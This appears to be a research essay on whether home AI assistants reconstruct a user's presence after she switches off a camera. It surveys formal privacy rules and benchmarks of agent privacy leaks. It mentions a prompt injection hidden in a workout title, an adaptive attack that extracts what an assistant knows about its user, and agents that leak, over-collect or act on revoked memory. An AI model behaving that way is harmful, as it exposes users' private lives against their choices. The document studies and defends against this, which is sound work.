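In both examples, the trigger is a phone call or an alarm, which doesn't depend on the inference. Some emergencies have no such trigger. An assistant could notice that someone who lives alone has collapsed only by tracking her activity continuously and looking for unusual gaps. If such cases were an exception, switching the data source off would have no effect. An older user may well want this service, but she should have to turn it on.

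### Fraud prevention

Fraud prevention benefits the company as well as the user, so a company has an incentive to define it broadly. The GDPR's preamble accepts data processing as a legitimate interest when it is strictly necessary to prevent fraud. In 2015 Visa announced an opt-in service that compares the location of a cardholder's phone with where the card is being used. If a bank inferred the location of a customer who had declined, for instance from her IP address, it would be bypassing her refusal for a purpose she might well approve of.

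Because fraud is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose 1 purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a location check catches 90% of the frauds but also flags 2% of honest purchases. Out of 100,000 purchases, it flags 90 frauds and 1,998 honest ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 20 is correct. At that rate, it is reasonable to message the customer to ask whether she made the purchase, but freezing her account while she is abroad is hard to justify. The bank could also send that message whenever a purchase is unusually large. If that stops nearly as much fraud, the bank doesn't strictly need to estimate her location.

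### Estimating age from behaviour

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use it over time and what age they gave. If it predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults who are wrongly restricted can prove their age with a selfie. Switching off memory wouldn't hide the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT, so age prediction could still work for a user who has switched off most other data sources.

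The protection mainly benefits children, who may not want it and have good reason to give a false age, so it is hard to rely on the user's refusal. Yan and colleagues make a related point about their own method, which could remove recommendations that suit children along with the stereotypes.

Even a good system is likely to make many errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 10% of the adults. It then restricts 90 minors and 90 adults, and misses ten minors. Accuracy may also be lower in real use than in tests. Garg's classifier, which used only wording, placed users in one of four age groups with 98% accuracy when it was trained and tested on conversations written by the same model. Its accuracy fell to 88% on conversations written by a different model. Real teenagers' conversations probably differ from role-played ones by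 more than the two models' conversations differ from each other.

The less intrusive alternatives to guessing a user's age have drawbacks. Asking for a date of birth is simple but easy to evade. Parents can settle the matter without any inference by linking a child's account to their own, but many won't. Checking everyone's identity documents would be more accurate than guessing, but it would collect far more sensitive data from adults. A guess that only decides which protections apply may therefore be the milder choice, as long as the company keeps only the answer "under 18" or "adult" and doesn't pass it to advertisers. That argument is weaker because an adult whom the system misjudges has to submit a selfie to correct an inference they never agreed to.

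## Rules an assistant could be given

An exception for fires or fraud presupposes a rule, which a developer has to state precisely enough for software to follow. Computer scientists have precisely defined several such restrictions on information, though mostly to solve other problems. Three of them are fairly close to the channel view, the information view and the context view.

### A camera that makes no difference

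The channel view matches *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for shared computers in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users doesn't interfere with another if the first group's use of certain commands doesn't affect what the second group sees. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the idea became a formal basis for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

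The definition compares two histories of the same machine. Let *w* be everything the users have done, in order, and let *P(w)* be the same list with the first group's commands crossed out. Noninterference requires that, for every possible history:

*what the second group sees after w = what it sees after P(w)*

A "user" can also be a program, so the camera can be the first group and the assistant the second. Once the camera sends nothing, removing its commands leaves the history unchanged, so the assistant satisfies the rule whatever it concludes from the lock, meter and Wi-Fi. Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach doesn't cover people inferring unauthorised information from authorised information, and reconstruction is an example of such inference.

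Under the rule, the separate security app's "person detected" alerts still count as use of the camera. There would be no alerts without the camera's activity, so the camera affects what the assistant sees.

The figures that the assistant learned from old footage, on how often the meter reads high when the user is in, are harder to judge. If the history starts when she pressed the switch, the assistant passes. If it starts when she installed the camera, crossing out the camera's activity also removes the footage behind those figures, and the assistant fails until it discards them. The definition doesn't specify the starting point, so a developer has to choose it.

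A developer could also apply the definition to the off switch, so that switching off the camera must not change what the assistant receives from any other source. This would forbid the assistant from turning on Wi-Fi sensing to make up for the lost picture, but not from starting to combine readings it already had.

Goguen and Meseguer thought that a security policy should start from what a particular community needs, and that only the last step, proving that a system satisfies the policy, is purely mathematical. If the user needs the assistant not to know when she is home, proving noninterference between the camera and the assistant is not enough, because the assistant could still infer it from other signals.

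### A limit on how far the odds can move

A noninterference rule could cover the user's presence instead of her camera, which would protect the information itself. The assistant would then have to see the same data whether she was home or out. But she opens the door when she comes home, so the rule would exclude any accurate reading from the lock.

A workable rule has to let the readings reveal a little. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy and Utility Preserving Sensor-Data Transformations*, use the term *inferential privacy* for protection measured by how much an observer's belief about a private fact changes after seeing the data. *Pufferfish privacy*, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2014, turns this into a limit. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) lists what a designer has to specify:

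- the secrets, meaning facts that someone might want to hide;
- the pairs of secrets that an observer shouldn't be able to tell apart;
- the probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data, each standing for a belief that an observer might hold.

The two secrets in a pair exclude each other, as *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) explains. In the household, the pair is "someone is at home" and "the house is empty". For every belief on the list and every possible output, the rule requires:

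*e^(−ε) ≤ P(output | someone is at home) ÷ P(output | the house is empty) ≤ e^ε*

The ratio in the middle is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, so the limit applies to the odds. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) points out that seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds by at most *e^ε*. The designer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value is stricter. At ε = 0.5, the odds can grow by a factor of up to 1.65, so an observer who starts at 50% could reach about 62%.

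With the invented figures from the first table, every reading breaks that limit:

| What the assistant receives | Largest change in the odds | Smallest ε that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | 3 | 1.10 |
| Meter | 4 | 1.39 |
| Wi-Fi | 5 | 1.61 |
| All three | 60 | 4.09 |

Unlike a cap on confidence, this limit still works if the user is at home nine evenings out of ten. The assistant may then start at 90% and go no higher than 93.7%.

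To bring the lock within the limit, software between the lock and the assistant would have to introduce errors. If it did this by sometimes reporting the opposite of the truth about whether the door has opened since five o'clock, it would have to do so on about 23% of evenings, chosen at random. A researcher studying thousands of homes can correct for errors like these, but a user who wants to know about one door can't.

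Each reading also uses up part of the allowance. If the lock, meter and Wi-Fi each had its own limit of 0.5, together they could multiply the odds by almost 4.5 and raise the assistant's estimate from 50% to 82%. For the combined factor to stay at 1.65, each could multiply the odds by only about 1.18.

The designer can also make mistakes with the outputs and the beliefs. After the user bought the dehumidifier, a high meter reading favoured "at home" by only 1.5 to 1, which is within the limit. But a low reading was four times as common in an empty house as in an occupied one, so the meter still failed. The guarantee also covers only the beliefs on the designer's list. If the list assumes that the meter and the Wi-Fi are independent once we know whether anyone is home, the guarantee doesn't cover a home with a television on a timer.

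Pufferfish gives the information view a clear meaning, but few households would accept the loss of detail in data their own assistant uses. It makes more sense for data that leaves the house, such as meter readings a company collects from many homes to plan its service, because the company doesn't need to know about one particular evening.

### A ban on acting through a stand-in

Anupam Datta, the computer scientist who urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, had already helped define such a rule. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) accept that nobody can guarantee that a company with detailed background knowledge can't infer a fact. They propose instead that its software "simulate ignorance" by keeping the fact and anything that stands in for it out of decisions.

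The rule from Datta and colleagues prohibits inappropriate *proxy use*. A step inside a program is a proxy use if its result is closely associated with the protected information and influences the program's output. A judge, which they call an "oracle", decides whether each proxy use is appropriate. They leave the choice of judge to others.

They illustrate the definition with a retailer like Target:

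- If the retailer picks out customers whose purchases indicate pregnancy and sends them advertisements for baby products, that is proxy use, even if no record contains the word "pregnant".
- If it chooses advertisements by purchases that, taken together, are unrelated to pregnancy, that isn't proxy use, although it could have worked out who was pregnant from the same data.
- If it also sends the baby advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant and never look at advertisements, the mailing list no longer correlates with pregnancy. It is still proxy use, because the step that detects pregnancy is still there and still decides who gets what.

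In the household, the assistant can read the lock to answer "is the door locked?", because no step in that answer is a proxy for whether anyone is at home. It can't use the lock to answer "who is at home?" unless someone has judged that use appropriate. The user might well approve of a proxy use such as adjusting the heating based on an occupancy estimate, but she probably wouldn't approve of using the same estimate to choose restaurant advertisements.

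Real stand-ins are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues measure their strength. If *X* is the result of the step and *Z* is the protected information, then:

*strength = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) ÷ H(X,Z)*

*H* measures uncertainty. *H(X|Z)* is the uncertainty left about *X* once *Z* is known, and *H(X,Z)* is the uncertainty about both together. The strength is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each reveals the other. With the invented figures, the door reading (whether it has opened since five) scores 0.07, and the meter and Wi-Fi readings score about 0.16 each. The combined estimate, which is "in" when at least two of the three readings suggest it, scores 0.27. A threshold of 0.2 would allow each reading on its own and flag the combination, but somebody has to pick the threshold, and a meter only slightly more informative would cross it.

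The method measures a step's influence by replacing its result with the one from another randomly chosen case and checking how often the output changes. If the heating follows the two-out-of-three estimate, swapping in another evening's estimate changes the heating about 49% of the time. If a separate routine reads only the bolt and locks the door, swapping the estimate never changes what that routine does.

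The strength formula counts association in both directions, which helps avoid the excessive breadth of a ban on everything derivable. With enough data, almost any fact can be predicted from all of it together, so a ban on using anything that predicts occupancy would cover most of what the assistant receives. A minute-by-minute record of power use may reveal whether the user is in, but no one could work out the record just from knowing that she is in. The record as a whole is therefore a poor stand-in for occupancy, and the assistant can use it to schedule the washing.

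The retailer's disguised mailing shows why an auditor can't rely on a program's outputs. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on what a program computes, ignoring how it is written, can meet four reasonable requirements at once. Their detector therefore examines the program's code. They tested it on decision trees, linear models and random forests, where each step is visible. A large language model has no such written steps, so the rule is much easier to enforce on a heating controller than on the model that talks to the user.

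The auditor also needs a sample in which the protected information is known. Testing whether a step in the program is a proxy for occupancy requires a record of which evenings someone was home, and the user has just switched off the device that kept that record. The company could test the program in volunteers' homes, but the results might not apply to the user's home if, for example, she has a television timer or a dehumidifier. The method also assumes that the company doesn't try to evade it.

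### Permissions for inferences

Users need a setting they can change, not just a definition of what is off limits. *DEEProtect* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2017) describes a system that replaces "allow the microphone" with permissions for particular inferences. For example, a voice-search app could be allowed to turn speech into text but not to identify the speaker.

DEEProtect intercepts sensor data before the app receives it and changes it in three stages. It first keeps only the features that the permitted inference needs. It then adds random noise to those that would also help with a forbidden inference. Finally, it rebuilds data that looks like ordinary sensor data, so existing apps work without changes. In the voice-search example, converting speech to text and recognising a voice both use certain measurements of the sound's frequencies, so DEEProtect adds noise to those measurements.

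The user's phone can keep a list of permitted inferences and treat all others as sensitive, including ones nobody has thought of. Or it can keep a list of sensitive inferences and protect only those, which usually leaves the data more useful. For the household, a list of permitted inferences would be safer, because the camera's owner can't be expected to foresee what a meter might reveal.

Malekzadeh and colleagues use a related method, which replaces revealing stretches of data with harmless ones. A step counter needs to recognise walking but not smoking, so their software changes smoking data to look like sitting or standing. In their tests, recognition of the other activities fell by less than 5 percentage points. With a further filter, the accuracy of identifying which of 24 people had produced the data fell from 96% to under 7%.

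These methods work well when the permitted inference and the forbidden one depend on different features. But automatic heating needs the same fact that the user may want to hide. If DEEProtect permits the inference "someone is at home" for the heating, the program that receives the data can also use it for any other purpose. Adding enough noise to hide her presence would also prevent the heating from detecting that she is home.

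It also matters who runs the filter. Liu and colleagues trust the phone's operating system and distrust the app. If one company makes a household's assistant, hub and lock, that company would also run the filter meant to limit its own inferences.

### A gate with a fixed purpose

Permission for a purpose deals with the heating better than permission for an inference. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes software that uses permission for a purpose to control an AI agent's access to data from someone's fitness watch. A language model that never sees the stored data turns the agent's question into a structured query. A gate written in ordinary code checks the query against a permission that covers one agent and one purpose. Other code then calculates the answer and releases the least detailed version that will do.

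An assistant could be given data at one of four levels of detail: a yes or no, a rough comparison with the user's normal range, actual values, or raw samples. At the second level, a scheduling assistant can learn that the user slept less than usual but not how long they slept. If the assistant asks for more detail than it is allowed, it gets a coarser answer instead of a refusal, because Kodathala and colleagues expected refusals to make assistants rephrase the question and try again.

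The user fixes the purpose when she gives permission. An agent can state a different purpose in a later request, but the gate only records it. In the household, an advertising program couldn't obtain the occupancy estimate by describing its work as "home comfort".

The researchers compared this arrangement with giving nine models either the whole record or unrestricted tools for fetching it. The data described ten invented people. In some tests, a user asked for something outside the agent's role, or a workout title contained a hidden instruction to reveal the person's weight.

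| Access to the data | Correct answers | Runs that disclosed withheld data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 83% | 55.0% |
| Unrestricted tools | 82% | 23.7% |
| AskWearables | 97% | 1 in 300 |

In the one failure under AskWearables, the model made up the figure. The restriction improved accuracy here because tested code did the arithmetic. On an outside set of answerable questions, the system was at first less accurate than a model given everything (50% against 56%). After two revisions, the two were equally accurate on new questions as worded (55% each), but the system was still less accurate when scored against that benchmark's own answers (40% against 47%).

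These tests show that an agent can't disclose a number it never received, but they don't rule out that it could infer one, because the scoring checked the agent's reply for particular values, such as weight or resting heart rate. An agent may also be able to piece together the details by asking for many coarse answers. The gate has a daily limit meant to prevent this, but Kodathala and colleagues didn't use it in the study.

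A refusal can reveal information. Suppose a user's partner asks every evening whether she is home, and the assistant refuses to answer only when she is. He would soon learn what the refusal means. The daily limit does avoid this problem, because it depends on how many answers the gate has already released and not on what the data shows. The household assistant should likewise give him the same reply every evening.

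With a gate like this, the heating controller could receive "warm" or "don't warm", and the language model could receive only the bolt's position. The model would then have much less information to reveal when the partner asked.

### A separate setting for inference

Kochar and colleagues would apply their separate inference setting only to inferences that go beyond the task the user requested, such as working out her characteristics to recommend products. The setting would stay off until she turned it on.

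The effect on the household depends on what counts as the task. If the user asked for heating that turns on when she is home and off when she leaves, estimating occupancy is part of the task, and the inference setting wouldn't stop it. Compiling a record of her evenings for advertisers would need her explicit agreement. Kochar and colleagues admit that it is hard to say where a task ends, and a company could define the task as broadly as "running the home".

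Their web-search prototype still computed the inferences that it kept out of the user's profile. Another prototype gives the user finer control over memory. She can have each conversation discarded, keep an archive that the assistant doesn't consult in later conversations, or keep the transcripts but forbid the assistant from using them to build a model of her. The last two options are more useful than deletion for someone who wants to look up old conversations herself.

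Assistants increasingly pass work to other programs, so a user's privacy preference has to be sent with the data. In a travel-planning prototype, the assistant attached the user's preference to every message it sent, so each program that received her data also received the preference. Attaching it did not change her itinerary. The standard protocols for connecting agents have no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers used a general-purpose one. A different prototype sent queries to eight technology publishers. Those that honoured the preference stopped recording the queries, but the company running the agent still logged almost as much as before.

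The prototype most relevant to new sensors compares each tool with the categories the user agreed to when she signed up. If an update adds a tool in a new category, the tool stays off until she approves it. In the household, this would stop an update from turning the Wi-Fi router into a presence detector without her permission.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also influence an assistant by publishing rules for its model. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI. It tells its models to respect the intent behind an instruction as well as the wording, and to ask for clarification where appropriate. A user who types "I've turned the camera off because I don't want you keeping track of when I'm in" has therefore given an instruction that also covers the lock, meter and Wi-Fi.

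A user who only presses the switch may not have given the model any instruction. OpenAI's definition of instructions covers its own rules and the text of messages from the company, the developer or the user. The model gets no information about the switch unless the surrounding software provides it, and information from a connected tool has no authority as an instruction. A developer who wants the model to treat "off" as a request has to write that request into a message.

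OpenAI generally ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. If the maker of the household assistant told the model to estimate occupancy, that instruction would normally override the user's objection, unless one of OpenAI's higher-ranking rules protected her.

The rank of the deference rule itself would matter too. OpenAI calls its lowest-ranked rules guidelines, and context or a user's history can implicitly override them. If deference were a guideline, the assistant might treat two years of automatic heating as permission to continue. The rule would be much safer one rank higher, as a user-level default, because only an explicit instruction from the user or developer could override it. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above a guideline.

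OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Judging by its title, that section is relevant to an assistant that wrongly says it can't tell whether the user is in. The notes list no changes on privacy or inference.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects agents to fill in details that an instruction leaves open, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. A switch marked "camera" leaves much open. But estimating occupancy has no side effect that anyone would notice, so a rule about side effects may not prevent it.

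In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its assistant, Claude, to be very helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring, and to avoid deceptive or unethical actions. To be honest, the assistant must not falsely deny what it can infer. The other aims don't settle whether the heating should keep responding to the user, because a thoughtful assistant could defend either choice.

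### A sample rule

A developer would need something more specific, and so would a user who wanted to know what to expect. A rule for the household assistant could read:

1. When the user switches off a source, the assistant stops using data from it, including copies that arrive through other apps.
2. The manufacturer publishes a list of what people or the assistant used that source to find out. For the camera, the list might be whether anyone is at home, who it is and which room they are in. The assistant doesn't combine other data to find out anything on the list, and doesn't start any new sensing that would reveal it.
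3. The assistant may still use every other source for the job the user connected it for. If it learns something on the list along the way, it doesn't store it, mention it or use it for anything else.
4. The user can allow an item on the list for a named purpose, such as heating. The assistant uses the result only for that purpose and then deletes it.
5. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it. A new conversation, a software update or a new device doesn't end it. It also covers patterns that the assistant learned from the source before she switched it off.
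6. If a smoke alarm goes off or someone in the house calls the emergency services, the assistant may use everything it has to help. It tells the user afterwards what it used. The manufacturer can't add other exceptions without her agreement.
7. When the user switches off a source, the assistant asks once whether the features that relied on it should continue by other means. If she doesn't answer, they stop or follow a timetable. It asks again only if she requests something that needs an item on the list.
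8. If she asks what the assistant can still work out, it answers from a record of the connected sources and what each program does with them.

The list in point 2 keeps the rule from covering everything a camera might show. It resembles the InMobi order, which named one kind of information and covered it even when it was inferred from other data. A manufacturer could make the list too short, particularly by leaving out what people saw for themselves in the live picture. The user's partner could once see whether she had a visitor, even if the assistant never registered it, so "who it is" has to cover guests.

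Under point 3, the assistant may remind her about her flight but may not tell her flatmate that the house will be empty. It may lock the door at eleven if she has told it to. However, it has to ask whether anyone is still out until she lets it use the estimate for locking up under point 4.

Fraud checks and age estimates would need their own settings and explanations. Otherwise a manufacturer could gradually turn point 6 into permission for anything it considered important.

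A user's restriction on a data source should be stored in her settings, where software can apply it to every conversation and she can see whether it is still in force. OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* that ChatGPT may cut the older parts of a very long conversation before the model sees it. If the only record of the restriction is a sentence she typed in March, the assistant may have lost it by June.

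Ordinary code can enforce much of this by blocking the camera's data, keeping the lock and meter readings from the language model, deleting results and refusing new sensors. It can't reliably stop a model from drawing conclusions, so point 2 depends mainly on giving the model fewer readings. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforced the user's choices with predictable mechanisms, such as ordinary code, instead of an AI model's judgement. None of the 21 combined such enforcement with a formally defined policy and little effort from the user.

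Some of those systems let people write permissions in their own words, which is easy for the user but leaves software to interpret them. If she writes "don't track me at home", an AI model might translate this into a ban on location data and still allow the use of meter data. A short form that names the items on the list, with a separate box for each purpose, would take her slightly longer to complete but leave less to interpretation.

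## Testing whether an assistant honours the switch

A user can't easily tell whether her assistant follows a rule like this. If the heating comes on at six, the assistant may be keeping to the timetable, or it may have worked out from the lock and the meter that she has just come home. Most tests of how AI agents handle private information check only whether the agent passes it to the wrong person.

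### What existing tests measure

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 125 office scenarios where they look things up in email, chats and meeting notes and then send someone a message. Each scenario normally contains four items that the message needs and four that the recipient shouldn't see. Across nine models, messages disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, partly because it shared less information overall. It passed on only 53% of the items the message needed, while seven of the other eight models passed on at least 87%.

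Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email updating a manager on job candidates, and the agent includes an applicant's criminal record from a background check. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code leaked information in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash running in Google's agent software did so in 94.4%. Everyday rates are probably much lower, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something.

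Comparisons within AgentCIScope are more informative than the overall rates. The same Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when run in a different agent program, OpenClaw, so testing a model doesn't establish how a product built on it will behave. Running every task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. The agents leaked credit-card information 17.1% of the time on average, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. Whether someone is at home seems closer to a booking than to a card number, so agents may leak it often.

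Asking the household assistant whether it would respect a switched-off camera would be a poor test, because an agent that knows a norm may not follow it. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,026 pairs of cases, each pair built from a single image. For example, it might be fine to send a photograph of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archivist, but wrong to send it to an employer screening job applicants. When asked whether sharing was appropriate, the model Qwen3-VL-30B was right 90.4% of the time. When it had to carry out the task, it leaked the image or its content in 91.6% of the cases where sharing was wrong. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 89.7% and 56.9%.

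These three tests would all miss an agent that collects too much and says nothing about it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents collect by giving ten of them 1,182 tasks that needed only a limited set of data and recording whether they fetched sensitive information beyond it. The rates ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. After each task, the researchers disabled the agent's tools and asked it about the sensitive information, to see what it would disclose from what it still held.

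One of PrivacyPeek's seven types of task comes close to testing reconstruction. In one example, an agent fetches a customer's itemised purchases, which it doesn't need and which imply that she is pregnant. Across the ten agents, the follow-up question drew out the sensitive conclusion in 53.3% of such tasks on average, the highest rate of the seven types. But PrivacyPeek counts fetching the purchases as the violation. The household assistant would pass that part of the test, because it has good reasons to hold the lock, meter and Wi-Fi readings.

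An auditor can also use an assistant's behaviour to infer what information it holds about its user. Li and colleagues designed an attack in which an outsider does this by sending the assistant ordinary requests, and a tester could use the same method. They scored it from 0 to 1, rewarding it for recovering facts the assistant held about the user and penalising wrong guesses. Over almost 49,000 test cases, it scored 0.619, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.100.

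Most of that advantage came from choosing each request based on the earlier replies. On a smaller set of cases, this approach scored 0.651, a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281, and the text of the assistant's first reply alone scored 0.003. A tester who read only one reply, or asked every assistant the same questions, could miss most of what an assistant was acting on.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) revokes a piece of text in an agent's memory, such as a company policy, and checks whether the agent still acts on it. On the two vulnerable systems, agents did so in 81.0% of runs when their instructions contained no rule against the action, and in 12.9% when they included one. A filter that kept revoked text out of the agent's searches reduced both figures to zero. This is encouraging for rules that ordinary code can enforce, but the test left no other data from which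 the agent could work out the revoked text.

None of these tests switches off one source while leaving on others that reveal the same fact. The deletion tests come closest, since MemCut removes a message but leaves evidence of its contents. But its measures, native and residual recovery, show only whether a model can still produce the secret when asked, not whether an assistant that could infer the secret would refrain from acting on it.

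### A test with the camera off

A more direct test could compare the household assistant's behaviour under three conditions. The design below is illustrative, and its scores are invented.

The tester simulates many evenings, with someone at home on a randomly chosen half of them, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The assistant does its usual work, and a separate program, the *observer*, tries to tell from the assistant's actions whether anyone is home. The observer has been trained on other evenings for which it knew the answer. It can see messages, replies and changes to the heating, and it can send requests of its own, but it can't see the camera or the sensor readings. If it could, the test would measure how well the observer can reconstruct the information instead of what the assistant gives away.

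In the first condition the camera is on. In the second it is off, and the lock, meter and Wi-Fi report as usual. In the third it is off, and the tester replaces the three readings with a full set from another evening, chosen without regard to whether anyone was in. The replacements look normal and are still correlated with one another, but they contain no information about tonight.

| Condition | Observer's accuracy: assistant that reconstructs | Observer's accuracy: assistant that holds back |
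|---|---|---|
| Camera on | 95% | 95% |
| Camera off, real readings | 90% | 52% |
| Camera off, readings from another evening | 50% | 50% |

The share of the camera's information that the assistant's behaviour still reveals is:

*retained share = (score with real readings − score with replaced readings) ÷ (score with camera on − score with replaced readings)*

For the first assistant this is (90 − 50) ÷ (95 − 50), or 89%, so switching off the camera made little difference to what its behaviour revealed. For the second it is (52 − 50) ÷ (95 − 50), or 4%.

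The third condition also checks the test. If the observer scored 70% there, it would be getting information about tonight by some other route. The camera might still be sending data through the security app, or the tester might have forgotten the user's calendar.

Whether an assistant passes depends on which of the three views the tester takes. On the channel view, both assistants pass as long as nothing from the camera reaches them. On the information view, only the second passes. On the context view, the tester needs a separate observer for each person or business that might receive the information, such as the user's partner or the advertising business. Each observer would see only what that recipient can see.

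This can expose side effects of a permitted use. Suppose the user has allowed the heating to respond to whether she is in, and her partner has the heating app on his phone. Even if the assistant refused all his questions, he could still find out whether she was in by looking at the thermostat. The partner's observer would score well, and the tester would know that the app needed changing.

A score of 52% may be luck. With 1,000 evenings in each condition, the difference between 52% and 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so the true retained share could plausibly be between zero and about 14%. With 10,000 evenings, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points and the range to roughly 1% to 8%. Simulated evenings are easy to generate, so there is little reason to use too few. The tester should also publish the three scores along with the ratio. If the observer scored only 55%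 with the camera on, the ratio's denominator would be just five points, and small chance errors in the scores would change the ratio a lot.

An observer with a modest score for one evening can still learn a lot about the user over many evenings. Suppose the observer is right 60% of the time, a retained share of only 22%, and the user always goes out on Tuesdays. If its mistakes on different evenings are independent, and it takes the majority of its guesses over 51 Tuesdays, it will correctly conclude that she is usually out about 93% of the time. A burglar would care more about this pattern than about any one evening, so the test should include an observer that watches for months.

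The observer sees only what the assistant does and says, so an assistant could pass while keeping a record headed "evenings at home" that nobody had asked about. After the simulated evenings, the tester should search the assistant's memory and stored files and question it with its tools disabled, as PrivacyPeek did.

### Holding back or not knowing

An assistant that scores 52% may be holding back, or it may be unable to work out whether the user is at home. To find out, the tester can give the same model the same readings in a separate session, tell it that the user has agreed, and ask whether she is at home. If it is right 90% of the time, the assistant was holding back. If it is right only 53% of the time, it could barely make the inference even with permission, and the next version of the model might behave differently.

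In tests that count only leaks, an assistant that fails to find a fact can easily look like one that withholds it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MemArena*, simulated 50 people's conversations over 15 days and tested whether personal assistants would tell someone a fact that person wasn't entitled to know. With four of the five memory set-ups, the main problem was that the memory failed to retrieve the fact, so an assistant that kept quiet wasn't necessarily showing restraint. The models leaked heavily when they were given the relevant conversations directly. Similarly, Fu and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-4.1 and found that the larger versions leaked more, which they think is partly because the smaller ones overlooked sensitive details in long documents.

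The tester should also train a simple program to predict occupancy from the readings, to measure how well they predict it. With the three yes-or-no readings in the first table, the best possible accuracy is about 86%. If the tester could predict occupancy from the assistant's behaviour with 90% accuracy, that would mean the assistant had more information, such as minute-by-minute readings or the calendar.

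### Permitted tasks and real exceptions

An assistant that stopped doing anything when the camera went off would reveal nothing, so the test has to include jobs the user still wants done, such as locking the door when she says so, running the washing machine when power is cheap and reminding her about a flight. The tester should score these jobs only in the first two conditions, because otherwise the assistant would be blamed for mishandling readings from the wrong evening.

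Wang and Zhang's tests of ways to stop image leaks in MPCI-Bench show why counting leaks alone can mislead. Telling one model, Mistral Large 3, to reason step by step before sharing an image reduced its leaks from 82.1% to 8.6% of the cases where sharing was wrong. But it also reduced sharing from 97.3% to 13.4% of the cases where sharing was right. A different prompt, which asked whether sharing would fit the privacy norms of the situation, left more leaks (29.6%) but kept permitted sharing at 92.0%.

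The strictest defence that Li and colleagues tried similarly reduced the assistant's performance, and no setting both eliminated the leak and matched the undefended assistant's performance. The household test may be easier to pass, because many of its permitted tasks don't depend on whether anyone is home.

Some evenings in the test should include real exceptions. If the smoke alarm goes off, an assistant that refuses to estimate whether anyone is inside has failed, even if it was discreet the rest of the year. If the user has allowed the estimate for heating, the heating should respond to it. The test should also include false exceptions. On an evening with no alarm, the partner might write "It's an emergency, is she in?" The assistant could offer to ring her or call for help, but it shouldn't treat his message as proof of an emergency.

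### How the user says "off"

The tester should also vary how the user switches off the source, and some of these variations should change how the assistant behaves. An assistant that treated a switch labelled "camera" exactly like one labelled "presence", or like a message saying "I don't want you keeping track of when I'm in", would be ignoring what the user had said.

Other changes shouldn't matter, such as whether she writes "turn the camera off" or "camera off please", or whether she did it today or three weeks ago. The wording of later requests shouldn't undo her choice either. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5 leaked more when a user stressed that the task was important and asked it to be thorough. When the user also listed places to look, the share of scenarios with a leak nearly doubled. Guo and colleagues used ten such patterns to write their tasks, including requests for a complete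 briefing or exact quotations. None of the patterns asked for private information directly. The household equivalent might be "Give my sister a full picture of how the house is running this week."

A warning can draw attention to the information it is meant to protect. Some PrivacyPeek records contained a notice that the information was confidential and for one role only. Five of the ten agents disclosed sensitive information at least 3 percentage points more often in those cases than in the rest, while three did so at least 3 points less often. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but a tester shouldn't assume that adding "the user has switched off the camera, so don't infer whether she is at home" to a model's instructions will help. They can check by running the test with and without that sentence.

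### Leaks through tone and timing

The assistant might reveal whether the user is home without ever mentioning it. It might send routine reminders only when she is there to read them, or end a message with "enjoy your evening in". It might answer her partner's question with the same refusal every night but take a second longer when the house is occupied, because it checks more readings first. The observer needs the time and length of every message as well as the words. It may also need network traffic, since Li and colleagues cite research that inferred users' traits from the network metadata of AI agents.

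A check that looks for forbidden statements would miss most of this leakage. Staab and colleagues describe leaks in which the agent leaves out the protected fact but gives a recipient enough context to deduce it. They point out that filters applied to finished messages have particular trouble with these leaks, because no message has to contain the fact. Scoring the observer's guesses avoids the problem because the score doesn't depend on how the information got out.

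But a low score shows only that this observer failed to detect a leak. Someone who knows the user well may infer more from a message than a program trained on data about strangers' evenings. The tester can use several observers, let them choose their own questions, and count the highest score. Even then, finding a leak is stronger evidence than finding none.

### Mistakes by the judge

The main score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as private, because the simulation records whether anyone was at home. But scoring the controls means judging whether a reply to the partner was appropriate or a reminder was good enough, and researchers usually give this job to another language model. The judging model agreed with people 83% to 91% of the time in CI-Work, and 92% of the time on a sample of 50 tasks in AgentCIScope.

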